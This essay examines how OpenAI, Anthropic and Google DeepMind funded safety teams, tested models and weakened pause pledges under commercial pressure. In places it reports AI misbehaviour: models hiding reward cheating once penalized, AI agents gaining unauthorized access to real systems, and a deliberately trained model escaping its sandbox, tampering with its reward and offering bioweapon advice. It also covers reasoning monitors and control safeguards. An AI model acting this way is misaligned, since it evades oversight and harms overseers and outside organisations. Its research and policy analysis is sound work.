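OpenAI's research on written reasoning is the best evidence for its defence of integration. A finding from March 2025 became part of the company's routine monitoring within about a year, which is what Altman and Brockman had promised when they argued for a tight feedback loop. The research also needed access to the newest models and to the people training them. In the same March study, OpenAI published the embarrassing result that an obvious way to improve its training would have taught a model to hide its cheating.

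But the record also fits Delaney and colleagues' prediction. The studies that OpenAI could apply soonest led to products or internal tools. None of those described here tested how to supervise a system whose work people couldn't check, even in a simulation like the weak-to-strong experiment. OpenAI's monitoring also depends on models that keep reasoning in readable text. The three safety researchers it fired in the autumn of 2026 said they had warned about designs that would make that reasoning harder to read. If OpenAI adopts such designs, it will give up the basis of its most promising work on oversight.

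Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a D+ for its preparation against existential risks, tied with Anthropic for the highest grade of any company. One reviewer called monitoring a model's written reasoning "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method", because the text may not show how the model really reached its answer. The March 2025 experiment partly answers this objection, since the text did reveal the cheating until the researchers penalized the model for revealing it.

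### Testing before release

A company can continue safety research while spending less time testing each new model. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, according to three people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reported that the company fitted the tests into a single week, and that a representative of its Preparedness team acknowledged the schedule had been "squeezed".

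OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, admitted that the launch had been stressful for employees but said that OpenAI had not cut corners on safety. Both accounts could be true if staff completed every required test under miserable conditions, but sending the invitations before testing suggests that nobody expected the tests to change the launch date.

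The end of Superalignment can't have caused the rushed testing of GPT-4o, though critics often cite the two together, because OpenAI launched the model days before the team was dissolved. Superalignment wasn't responsible for checking models before release, and its presence evidently didn't protect the people who were. The rushed tests are better evidence of pressure to meet launch dates, which may also have harmed Superalignment, than of any effect of closing the team.

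In April 2025, after OpenAI had ended both long-horizon teams, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that the company was giving testers days to assess new models. One current tester told the newspaper that OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that tests sometimes lasted less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

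OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so time alone is a poor measure of care. Some tests are harder to speed up, such as experiments on whether a model helps a beginner do something dangerous, because people need time to learn and try. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the same report, said the sources also complained that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was giving it fewer resources. Outsiders could judge that claim if OpenAI published the staff hours and computing power it spent on testing each model.

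The six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 are also an awkward baseline, because that testing took place in 2022 and early 2023, before Superalignment existed. By May 2024 OpenAI was testing GPT-4o in a week, so most of the reported fall in testing time came before it dissolved either team.

By July 2026, OpenAI's safety testing looked stronger in its range than in its timing. Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI covered more kinds of risk than any other company, and the institute ranked it first for risk assessment. But OpenAI disclosed that many of its employees had already been using one model for some time when outside testers finished their work on it. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. None of the other eight companies had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may have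 been criticized partly because it disclosed more.

### The 2025 Preparedness Framework

Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with them through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its models, which moved the check from before a model's release to after it.

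OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, ensure it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the damage, but the clause still makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on its least careful rival. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute considered the clause a retreat from earlier commitments. Reviewers also objected that company leaders can overrule the framework's internal Safety Advisory Group.

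The revision made OpenAI's safety framework more demanding about distant dangers but less demanding about social harms. It lists safeguards against models that pursue aims of their own, including AI monitors, compulsory human approval for some actions, and records that the model can't edit. It requires such safeguards before OpenAI widely uses a model with "High" cyber capability inside the company. OpenAI planned in more detail for models that escape control but dropped a category about harm to public debate, which resembles the shift in topics that Strauss and colleagues found in company research.

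In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No published investigation is known to have traced the attack to how OpenAI organized its safety teams. Experts asked whether the company had followed its own framework, and some thought the models might have entered a risk category that required OpenAI to pause their development temporarily (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many experts also had questions about Anthropic's practices because it had disclosed breaches of its own.

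OpenAI's call in September 2026 for safety cases before large training runs is evidence in the other direction. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A company that writes one before training has to justify a system that doesn't exist yet. This is long-horizon work, and it would give researchers who study future models a say in whether the company builds them.

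The methods for doing this are still immature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, has an appendix listing work by the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and several companies, much of it presented as sketches and templates. None of the alignment safety cases it cites had passed formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired that autumn, co-wrote one of the listed templates. OpenAI's proposal could create demand for better methods, but its value depends on whether the company would cancel a training run that failed the test.

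### Why before and after are hard to compare

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. On the institute's list, OpenAI's research output rose from 2 papers in 2023 to 9 in 2025. These counts don't show how the closure affected output, because other things changed in those two years and might have raised the count even further if the team had survived.

Economists often deal with this using difference in differences, a method that subtracts the trend at a similar organization that didn't make the change. For OpenAI, the result depends on the choice of comparison company.

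| Company used for comparison | OpenAI's relative change, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI's relative change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 papers more | 1 paper fewer |
| Anthropic | 6 papers fewer | 12 papers fewer |

OpenAI's count rose by 7 from 2023 to 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell by 4, a difference of 11 in OpenAI's favor. Anthropic's rose by 13, which is 6 more than OpenAI's. OpenAI looks worse in both comparisons if they start in 2024, when much of the published work came from the old team. Each comparison is valid only if OpenAI would have followed the same trend as the other company had it kept its team, and there is no reason to assume that.

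Anthropic is a particularly bad comparison because Leike and John Schulman joined it after leaving OpenAI. If they helped Anthropic publish more, the breakup raised Anthropic's count and lowered OpenAI's, so the difference between the two exaggerates how much research the field lost.

OpenAI's technology changed at the same time as its teams, so the effects of the reorganization are hard to isolate. The studies of written reasoning depended on OpenAI's first reasoning models, which it released in the autumn of 2024. Superalignment couldn't have published that research in 2023, and nobody can know whether it would have done the work sooner or better than the groups that replaced it. Changes in testing time are also hard to attribute to the reorganization, since better automation and more frequent releases would have shortened the time per model under any team structure.

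The change in research priorities may also have come before the team's dissolution. If OpenAI's leaders had already decided to concentrate on methods they could use within a year or two, they would have had less reason to keep a separate team for the longer term. That decision would explain both the dissolution and the later choice of subjects, and counting papers would not reveal it.

Tracking individual researchers avoids some of these difficulties. For example, at most five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper could have continued that work at OpenAI after August 2024. A better test would record what everyone on the Superalignment team in May 2024 published over the next two years, where they worked, and whether the work dealt with supervising systems more capable than humans. Most of this information is public, except for a complete list of the team's members, which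 OpenAI could supply.

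## Safety teams at Anthropic and Google under the same market pressure

Anthropic and Google offer a partial indication of what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its teams, which can't be determined from OpenAI's record. They sell chatbots to many of the same customers, recruit the same researchers and need enormous amounts of computing power. If product competition were enough to end teams working on long-term safety, it should have ended theirs too.

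Anthropic and Google still had safety teams in 2026, but both had weakened their promises about future systems, and Google had dismantled some of its ethics work years earlier.

### Leike's team at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike joined the company about two weeks after resigning from OpenAI over its priorities, to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which had all been part of Superalignment's program. His later description of the team adds resistance to jailbreaks, a more immediate concern for a company that offers a chatbot.

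According to Data Phoenix, Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company's existing scalable-oversight researchers would report to Leike. Anthropic was therefore putting a well-known leader in charge of work it was already doing. Leike's team began under a science chief and survived, so that arrangement doesn't necessarily end alignment research. This is relevant to OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026, which critics saw as a demotion for safety.

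Anthropic's lead on the Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers comes from Leike's team and from the company's groups for interpretability, safeguards and testing dangerous abilities.

One experiment closely resembles the third part of Superalignment's plan, which was to train misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, choosing ones that a model could cheat on. They then placed it in simulated cybersecurity tests, with another model imitating the computer systems it tried to use. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons if that would satisfy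 a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show that cheating caused the real incidents involving Anthropic's models that summer, though Anthropic suspects it contributed.

In another study from August 2026, Anthropic had its Claude models devise methods for correcting alignment failures, which is close to the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted in 2023. Anthropic called the findings encouraging but said the failures were narrower than those in real products and that it hadn't tested whether the corrections would last through extensive further training.

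Much of Anthropic's other work concerns models that already exist. March 2026 entries on its *Alignment Science Blog* describe a search for the kinds of question that make a model act out of character, a measure of how easily someone can tell an audit from real use, and an automated agent for safety training. Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would favour research with quick returns therefore seems to fit Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

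Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its staff or compute goes to this research. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers each had. In the published replies, Anthropic named several teams but gave no headcounts, and OpenAI gave none either. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported more than ten people.

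### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI.

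Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company will delay development as needed, but only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" over its competitors. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one company could be counterproductive if the others carried on. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to binding the company in advance.

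If a rival is about to build the same system, a pause by Anthropic might only give the lead to a less careful company. But the pledge to pause also gave Anthropic a reason to prepare safeguards early, because being late would be expensive, and it gave outsiders a commitment they could cite. GovAI noted that frameworks of this kind had become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

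The new condition is weakest when competing companies are closely matched, which is also when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now relies more on publishing its plans and risks. The policy provides for regular risk reports, with external review, and a roadmap of safety goals. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and warns that many of the goals will need large efforts across the company. These documents may be more informative than the old pledge, but Anthropic can continue training if it misses a published goal. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its commitments has to check which version applies.

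Google DeepMind retreated more gradually. In the first version of its safety framework, it wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if a model advanced beyond its safeguards. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most serious risk threshold with one to continue "with mitigations", and OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in 2025.

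Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. All four companies weakened their promises, including the two that kept their long-horizon teams. This makes sense if competition mainly weakens the commitments that are most expensive to keep. A company of this size can easily afford a few dozen alignment researchers, but pausing a model could lose it a large part of its market.

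### Moving product engineers to security

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In a 31 August post about its response, the company reported that roughly 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

Anthropic wrote that the move began in early April, because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for thieves and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Fortune (2026) also dated the move to April, relaying the company's account. Anthropic didn't yet know about the incidents. The earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)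 described the move in the present tense, as a reallocation under way, so readers could easily take it as a reaction to the incidents.

Researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

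In 2023 Meta moved its Responsible AI staff the opposite way, from a safety team to the group building new products. Anthropic's case is good evidence that a company facing the same competition can take people off products, at least for a few months, but poor evidence about long-term work, because protecting a valuable model from theft is in any company's commercial interest. Anthropic also wrote that the security effort took precedence over other work, "including research", where necessary, but didn't specify whether alignment researchers lost time.

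The same post describes pressure at Anthropic, whose safety teams were intact. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them for flaws that let a model cheat. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

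After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and kept its riskier training environments out of use for several weeks. It did this even though it had dropped its pledge six months earlier, but the pauses were short and covered only part of its training.

Anthropic's safety staff didn't foresee the incidents either, and the company admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. That is a fair criticism, since Anthropic, despite its strong alignment team, had mostly reviewed only samples of test transcripts after the event.

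### Google's ethics teams, 2020 to 2024

Google's conflicts over AI ethics began two years before ChatGPT. In December 2020 it dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. The newsletter report *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell as two key researchers whom the company dismissed before it reorganized its work in their field.

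Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google was bringing its responsible-AI teams together. The company put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge, and in May 2021 she announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later, the company gave Tech Brew (2022) few details about the expansion. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team that February, thought the plan was more marketing than reality and said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams were still growing.

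Google's dispute with Gebru was about what its researchers could publish. Her dismissal came before the AI race of 2023, so the race can't explain it. Neither can a shortage of money or chips, since Google promised within months to spend more on ethics. A company can therefore increase its ethics budget while removing people whose conclusions it dislikes, and a count of staff or spending wouldn't show this.

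Google's Responsible Innovation team did much the same job as Microsoft's ethics and society team. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes how Gennai founded the team in 2018 to put the company's AI principles into practice, drawing on specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. In early 2024 Gennai suddenly left the team, and Google moved 90% of its members to the trust and safety group in its global affairs division, according to press reports summarized in Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees questioned whether the company would still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

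In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models. Google wanted the teams closer to where it builds the models, according to *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push* (Robson, 2024). Microsoft and Meta had made the same argument for embedding their teams, and Google made it while trying to catch up in generative AI.

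### Google DeepMind's safety organization

Between those two changes, in February 2024, Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organization. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer science professor who had worked on safety at the self-driving car company Waymo, would lead it while keeping her university lab, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). Wiggers wrote in *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment* that it combined existing safety teams with a new one for AGI. Google was therefore partly renaming existing work, and we can't tell from the announcement how many people it added.

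The organization has lasted longer than Superalignment did. Dragan's profile on the website of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, still listed her as director in July 2026 (*Anca Dragan*), and another profile, *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, shows that the AGI team had its own leader in March. OpenAI created and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the meantime.

Within about three months in early 2024, Google dispersed most of a team that reviewed its current projects and set up one to study AGI. This complicates the idea that long-term work is the first to suffer, and it matches Strauss and colleagues' finding that companies' research increasingly favoured alignment over ethics and bias. The work closest to Google's products was more vulnerable, perhaps because reviewers of current projects can delay a launch and AGI researchers usually can't.

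Google DeepMind also published a detailed research agenda in April 2025. It divides the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. To address misalignment, it proposes that developers first try to train the model to behave well, then add security measures that should work even if the training fails. Before deploying a model, they would write a safety case, arguing either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that their controls would catch any harmful behaviour.

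In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The researchers now test their methods on substitute tasks with measurable results, such as uncovering a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. They gave scientific reasons for the change, including the limited success of the older approach, and they still describe their purpose as making AGI go well. But the change would also have suited a manager who wanted faster results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial pressure influenced it.

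### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, allows a rough comparison of the companies. Its seven reviewers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. They assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

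| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

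Microsoft is not among the nine companies scored. OpenAI, which closed its long-horizon teams, scored below Anthropic and above Google DeepMind, and both of those companies kept theirs. If having such a team strongly affected a company's score, OpenAI should have scored lower than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is modest, and the two received the same grade in existential safety, the area closest to Superalignment's work. The reviewers also gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, although one thought Anthropic's retreat from the pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

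The index has serious limits. The institute had to assume that companies' official statements were true, and it could not observe safety culture. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and their evidence ended on 3 June, before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now, which measures the company's opinion more than its practice.

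### Why some teams survive

Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their long-horizon safety teams under the same market pressure, so that pressure doesn't by itself end such teams. The two companies differ from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in too many other ways to tell what protected their teams.

Anthropic's founders made safety part of its identity from the start, and the company set up a trust whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a growing share of its directors. Google can pay for research with advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI has had to keep raising money from investors. Any of these differences could explain why a team lasted, but three companies are too few to tell which ones mattered.

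Safety also helps Anthropic compete. Fortune suggested in 2024 that distrust of Altman was helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. If customers and job candidates choose a company partly because it seems careful, closing its alignment team would damage the business, so market pressure would help preserve the team. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Leike called Superalignment an effective retention tool and OpenAI closed it anyway. A reputation for safety probably protects a team only if it matters to enough of the people the company needs.

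The teams aren't independent cases either, since Leike left OpenAI's safety team to lead one at Anthropic. A comparison limited to Anthropic and Google also leaves out companies like xAI, which competes in the same market and where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Most of the evidence about Anthropic and Google comes from the companies themselves, whereas much of what is known about OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment came from people who left or spoke anonymously, and who may not represent staff as a whole. Anthropic has had some public critics of this kind, but fewer. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His warning was about the race to superintelligence and is not evidence of how Anthropic divides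 its resources.

No one has published even an anonymous estimate of the compute Leike's team at Anthropic receives, so outsiders can't tell whether he gets a larger share there than he did at OpenAI.

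## Interview studies and economic models of how companies divide resources

Social scientists have interviewed ethics staff at many other companies, usually promising them anonymity. Other researchers have built simple models of how an employee, a company or a group of rivals divides effort between safety and other work. This research doesn't depend on what happened to the four teams, so it can help show whether their treatment was unusual among technology companies.

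Nearly all the interviewees did responsible-AI work, so the interviews bear more directly on Microsoft and Meta than on OpenAI's long-horizon teams.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. They started with their own contacts and asked each person to recommend others (snowball sampling), leaving out people who only did research. Eleven of the 26 volunteered to do responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

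*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, though four worked on machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers started with a list of 85 professionals with varied jobs and backgrounds, then added names from referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. They contacted more than 150 people, and about one in six took part. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against it. The sample may leave out people with the worst experiences, as well as people who were content and had nothing to report.

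*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of this research, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them contained reports that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and the finding is unfavorable to their employer.

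But 120 out of 161 studies doesn't mean three-quarters of companies, because about 80% of the studies included Americans, and researchers who recruit through professional networks may keep reaching similar people. Staff asked about obstacles will also tend to mention time and money, whatever their job. To show that ethics staff are worse off than others, researchers would have to ask, say, technical writers the same questions.

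In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, which gives better evidence of change. The practitioners thought that companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Deng and colleagues found similar progress elsewhere, including more specialized jobs and more routine testing for bias, but also large remaining staffing gaps between responsible AI and core development. So a company's interest in responsible AI can grow while the people working on it remain short of resources.

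### Authority, deadlines and reorganizations

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams friendly, but the interviewees had no power to insist on anything. A former engineer at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Another interviewee said her team wouldn't have existed without some support from leaders, but she wanted them to also provide staff time and let the team require changes before a launch.

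Product managers controlled the schedule and often the money. They tended to consult ethics staff late, sometimes after engineers had trained the model, when almost any recommendation threatened the launch date. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. More recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe the same problem, with deadlines that left time only for superficial bias checks. An interviewee in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another interview study, complained that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery", almost the same phrase Leike used when he left OpenAI.

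Frequent reorganizations are especially hard on people who rely on persuasion. An intern on one of these teams had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had tried. Each reshuffle also broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent months building. Product teams found the reshuffles stressful too, so companies weren't necessarily targeting ethics staff, but the damage was probably greater for people without formal authority. That may be part of what happened to the projects Miles Brundage handed over at OpenAI, which lost their new team after sixteen months.

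*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with people who applied AI ethics to products, describes repeated layoffs on AI ethics teams over the previous three years. Because the teams were small and new, contractors and volunteers did much of the work.

Very little of this research covers the people who worry about future AI systems. The closest is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews from August and September 2025. Researchers at frontier companies described massive commercial incentives and rapid development. They said their companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and one researcher was impressed that leaders raised the dangers without prompting. This fits Brundage's remark that OpenAI's leaders would not find his assessment controversial. But such talk is poor evidence of how a company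 divides its resources, since leaders can discuss a danger openly and still refuse a team's request for chips.

### What the studies found about central teams and embedding

The interview studies don't consistently favour either arrangement. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), a study of how practitioners put responsible-AI values into effect, describes central advisory teams that "were not always set up to succeed". A manager who ran such a program at a large company said product teams had no fixed way of working with it. Ali and colleagues asked product managers they knew at big technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the result is a bad sign for a team that depends on colleagues coming to it for advice.

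A central team also doesn't make engineers care. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one organization in 2023. They had planned to improve its templates and checklists, but decided the bigger problem was that staff felt the process didn't apply to them and resisted it.

Some evidence supports putting ethics work closer to engineers. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that developers were more likely to use resources built into software they already worked with, while company-wide charters mostly served as references that nobody enforced. This supports embedding tools and checklists, but not necessarily embedding all of a company's specialists and closing their team.

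Rakova and colleagues found a drawback to embedding specialists in product teams. Embedded interviewees often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, because those were the numbers their team reported. An embedded specialist gets earlier access to a product but may also adopt the product team's goals.

The results look better when reviewers take part early and can stop a project. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several early ideas for AI products at once, weighing ethical risks alongside commercial goals. Ethical risks often took precedence, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. Those ideas were easy to reject because nobody had yet built the products or promised them to customers. At Rakova and colleagues' workshop at a machine-learning conference, several groups wanted a veto that other considerations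 couldn't override. Neither Microsoft's ethics team nor OpenAI's long-horizon teams are known to have had such a veto, although all were separate units.

### The Holmström and Milgrom result

In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed how employees divide their effort between tasks when some are much easier to measure than others. They explained that paying more for results on the measurable tasks gives employees a reason to spend less time on the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get better scores but less of what the tests leave out.

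An engineer on a flat salary might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week building new features and the other ten looking for ways they might hurt people, because she thinks both are worthwhile. Her employer then introduces a bonus for every feature she finishes. It would like to reward her for preventing harm too, but it can't count harms that never happened. She now gives up bonus pay for every hour she spends on checks, so if she finds the two tasks equally tiring, she has a reason to stop checking altogether.

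Dave, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, similarly said that quarterly goals "will get in the way", however much people want to do a good job. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing the product down. He never saw anyone produce such evidence.

Ethics targets can help, but staff will then aim at whatever the targets measure. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which people kept up documentation for longer once it became part of their performance goals. In other studies, practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. Holmström and Milgrom advised that an employer who cares about unmeasurable work may do better with weak bonuses or none, and should give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people where possible.

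That last piece of advice supports central teams, since specialists with their own manager and goals don't lose a bonus when a launch slips. It counts against Meta's dispersal of its Responsible AI team. But Meta hasn't disclosed how it evaluated those employees after the move, so outsiders can't tell whether the bonus problem arose.

The theory explains less about Superalignment, whose members already had a separate unit and didn't drift into product work. It could apply to the executives above them, whom investors judge by users and revenue, because progress on aligning a superhuman system can't be measured each quarter. There is no direct evidence of how OpenAI's directors or investors weighed that progress against users and revenue. The theory also doesn't account for conflict between executives. In the theory, reputation matters only if someone rewards employees for protecting it, and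 regulation matters only if it makes a neglected task easier to measure or increases the penalty for skipping it.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Even a company with no distorted bonuses has to divide its chips. Suppose it has H chips in all and values their use as follows:

value = A·log(product chips) + B·log(safety chips)

The logarithm means that every doubling of the chips for one purpose adds the same amount of value, so the thousandth chip adds less than the tenth. A and B are the weights the company gives to product and safety. The company gets the most value when moving a chip from one purpose to the other would gain nothing, which happens when A ÷ product chips equals B ÷ safety chips. The best share for safety is therefore B ÷ (A + B).

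| | A | B | Total chips | Safety share | Safety chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Products become more valuable | 19 | 1 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The company also buys four times as many chips | 19 | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Products become far more valuable, with 2.5 times the chips | 49 | 1 | 250 | 2% | 5 |

B never changes, so the company values safety research as much in the last row as in the first. Safety's share still falls because the product has become worth more. Whether safety researchers have fewer chips depends on how fast the total grows. In the third row, a critic could correctly report that safety's share had fallen by three-quarters even though the company hadn't taken away any chips.

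A falling share is therefore weak evidence of falling effort. For example, Microsoft's full-time responsible-AI staff grew in 2023, whether or not their share of its AI workforce fell. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI is stronger evidence because it describes a fall in the number of people, which growth elsewhere in the company can't explain.

The insiders' estimate that Superalignment received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute is harder to interpret. If the team had started with a fifth of all OpenAI's chips, the total would have had to grow tenfold for the team to keep the same number of chips at a 2% share, and twentyfold at 1%. That much growth is very unlikely in the ten months the team lasted. But the team may never have had a fifth, because OpenAI's pledge set no schedule. The model can't show whether it did, since it describes the best division of chips and not what a company promised.

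Long-horizon research also does worse than the table implies, because its results arrive late. If managers value a benefit 30% less for each year they have to wait, research that pays off in four years is worth 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of what it would be worth today. With B down from 1 to 0.24 and A still at 4, the best share falls from 20% to under 6%. Safety work needed for the next release loses almost none of its value. This could explain why OpenAI kept testing for dangerous capabilities but ended the teams that worked on longer-term problems, even if no one at the company was hostile to them.

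The 20% share is best for the company. If an accident would do four times as much damage to the world as to the company, B would be 4 from the world's point of view, and the best share would be 50%. Under this formula, a company can choose sensibly for itself and still devote too little to safety, as Brundage argued about commercial incentives.

The formula's logarithms also make the first few chips for safety extremely valuable, so a company should never cut safety to zero. That fits a company that keeps safety work going in other groups, but the model cannot explain why a company would close a separate team, because the formula includes only chips. A small team takes as much of a manager's attention and causes as many arguments over launches as a large one, which explains the closing of a team of seven better than a shortage of chips does.

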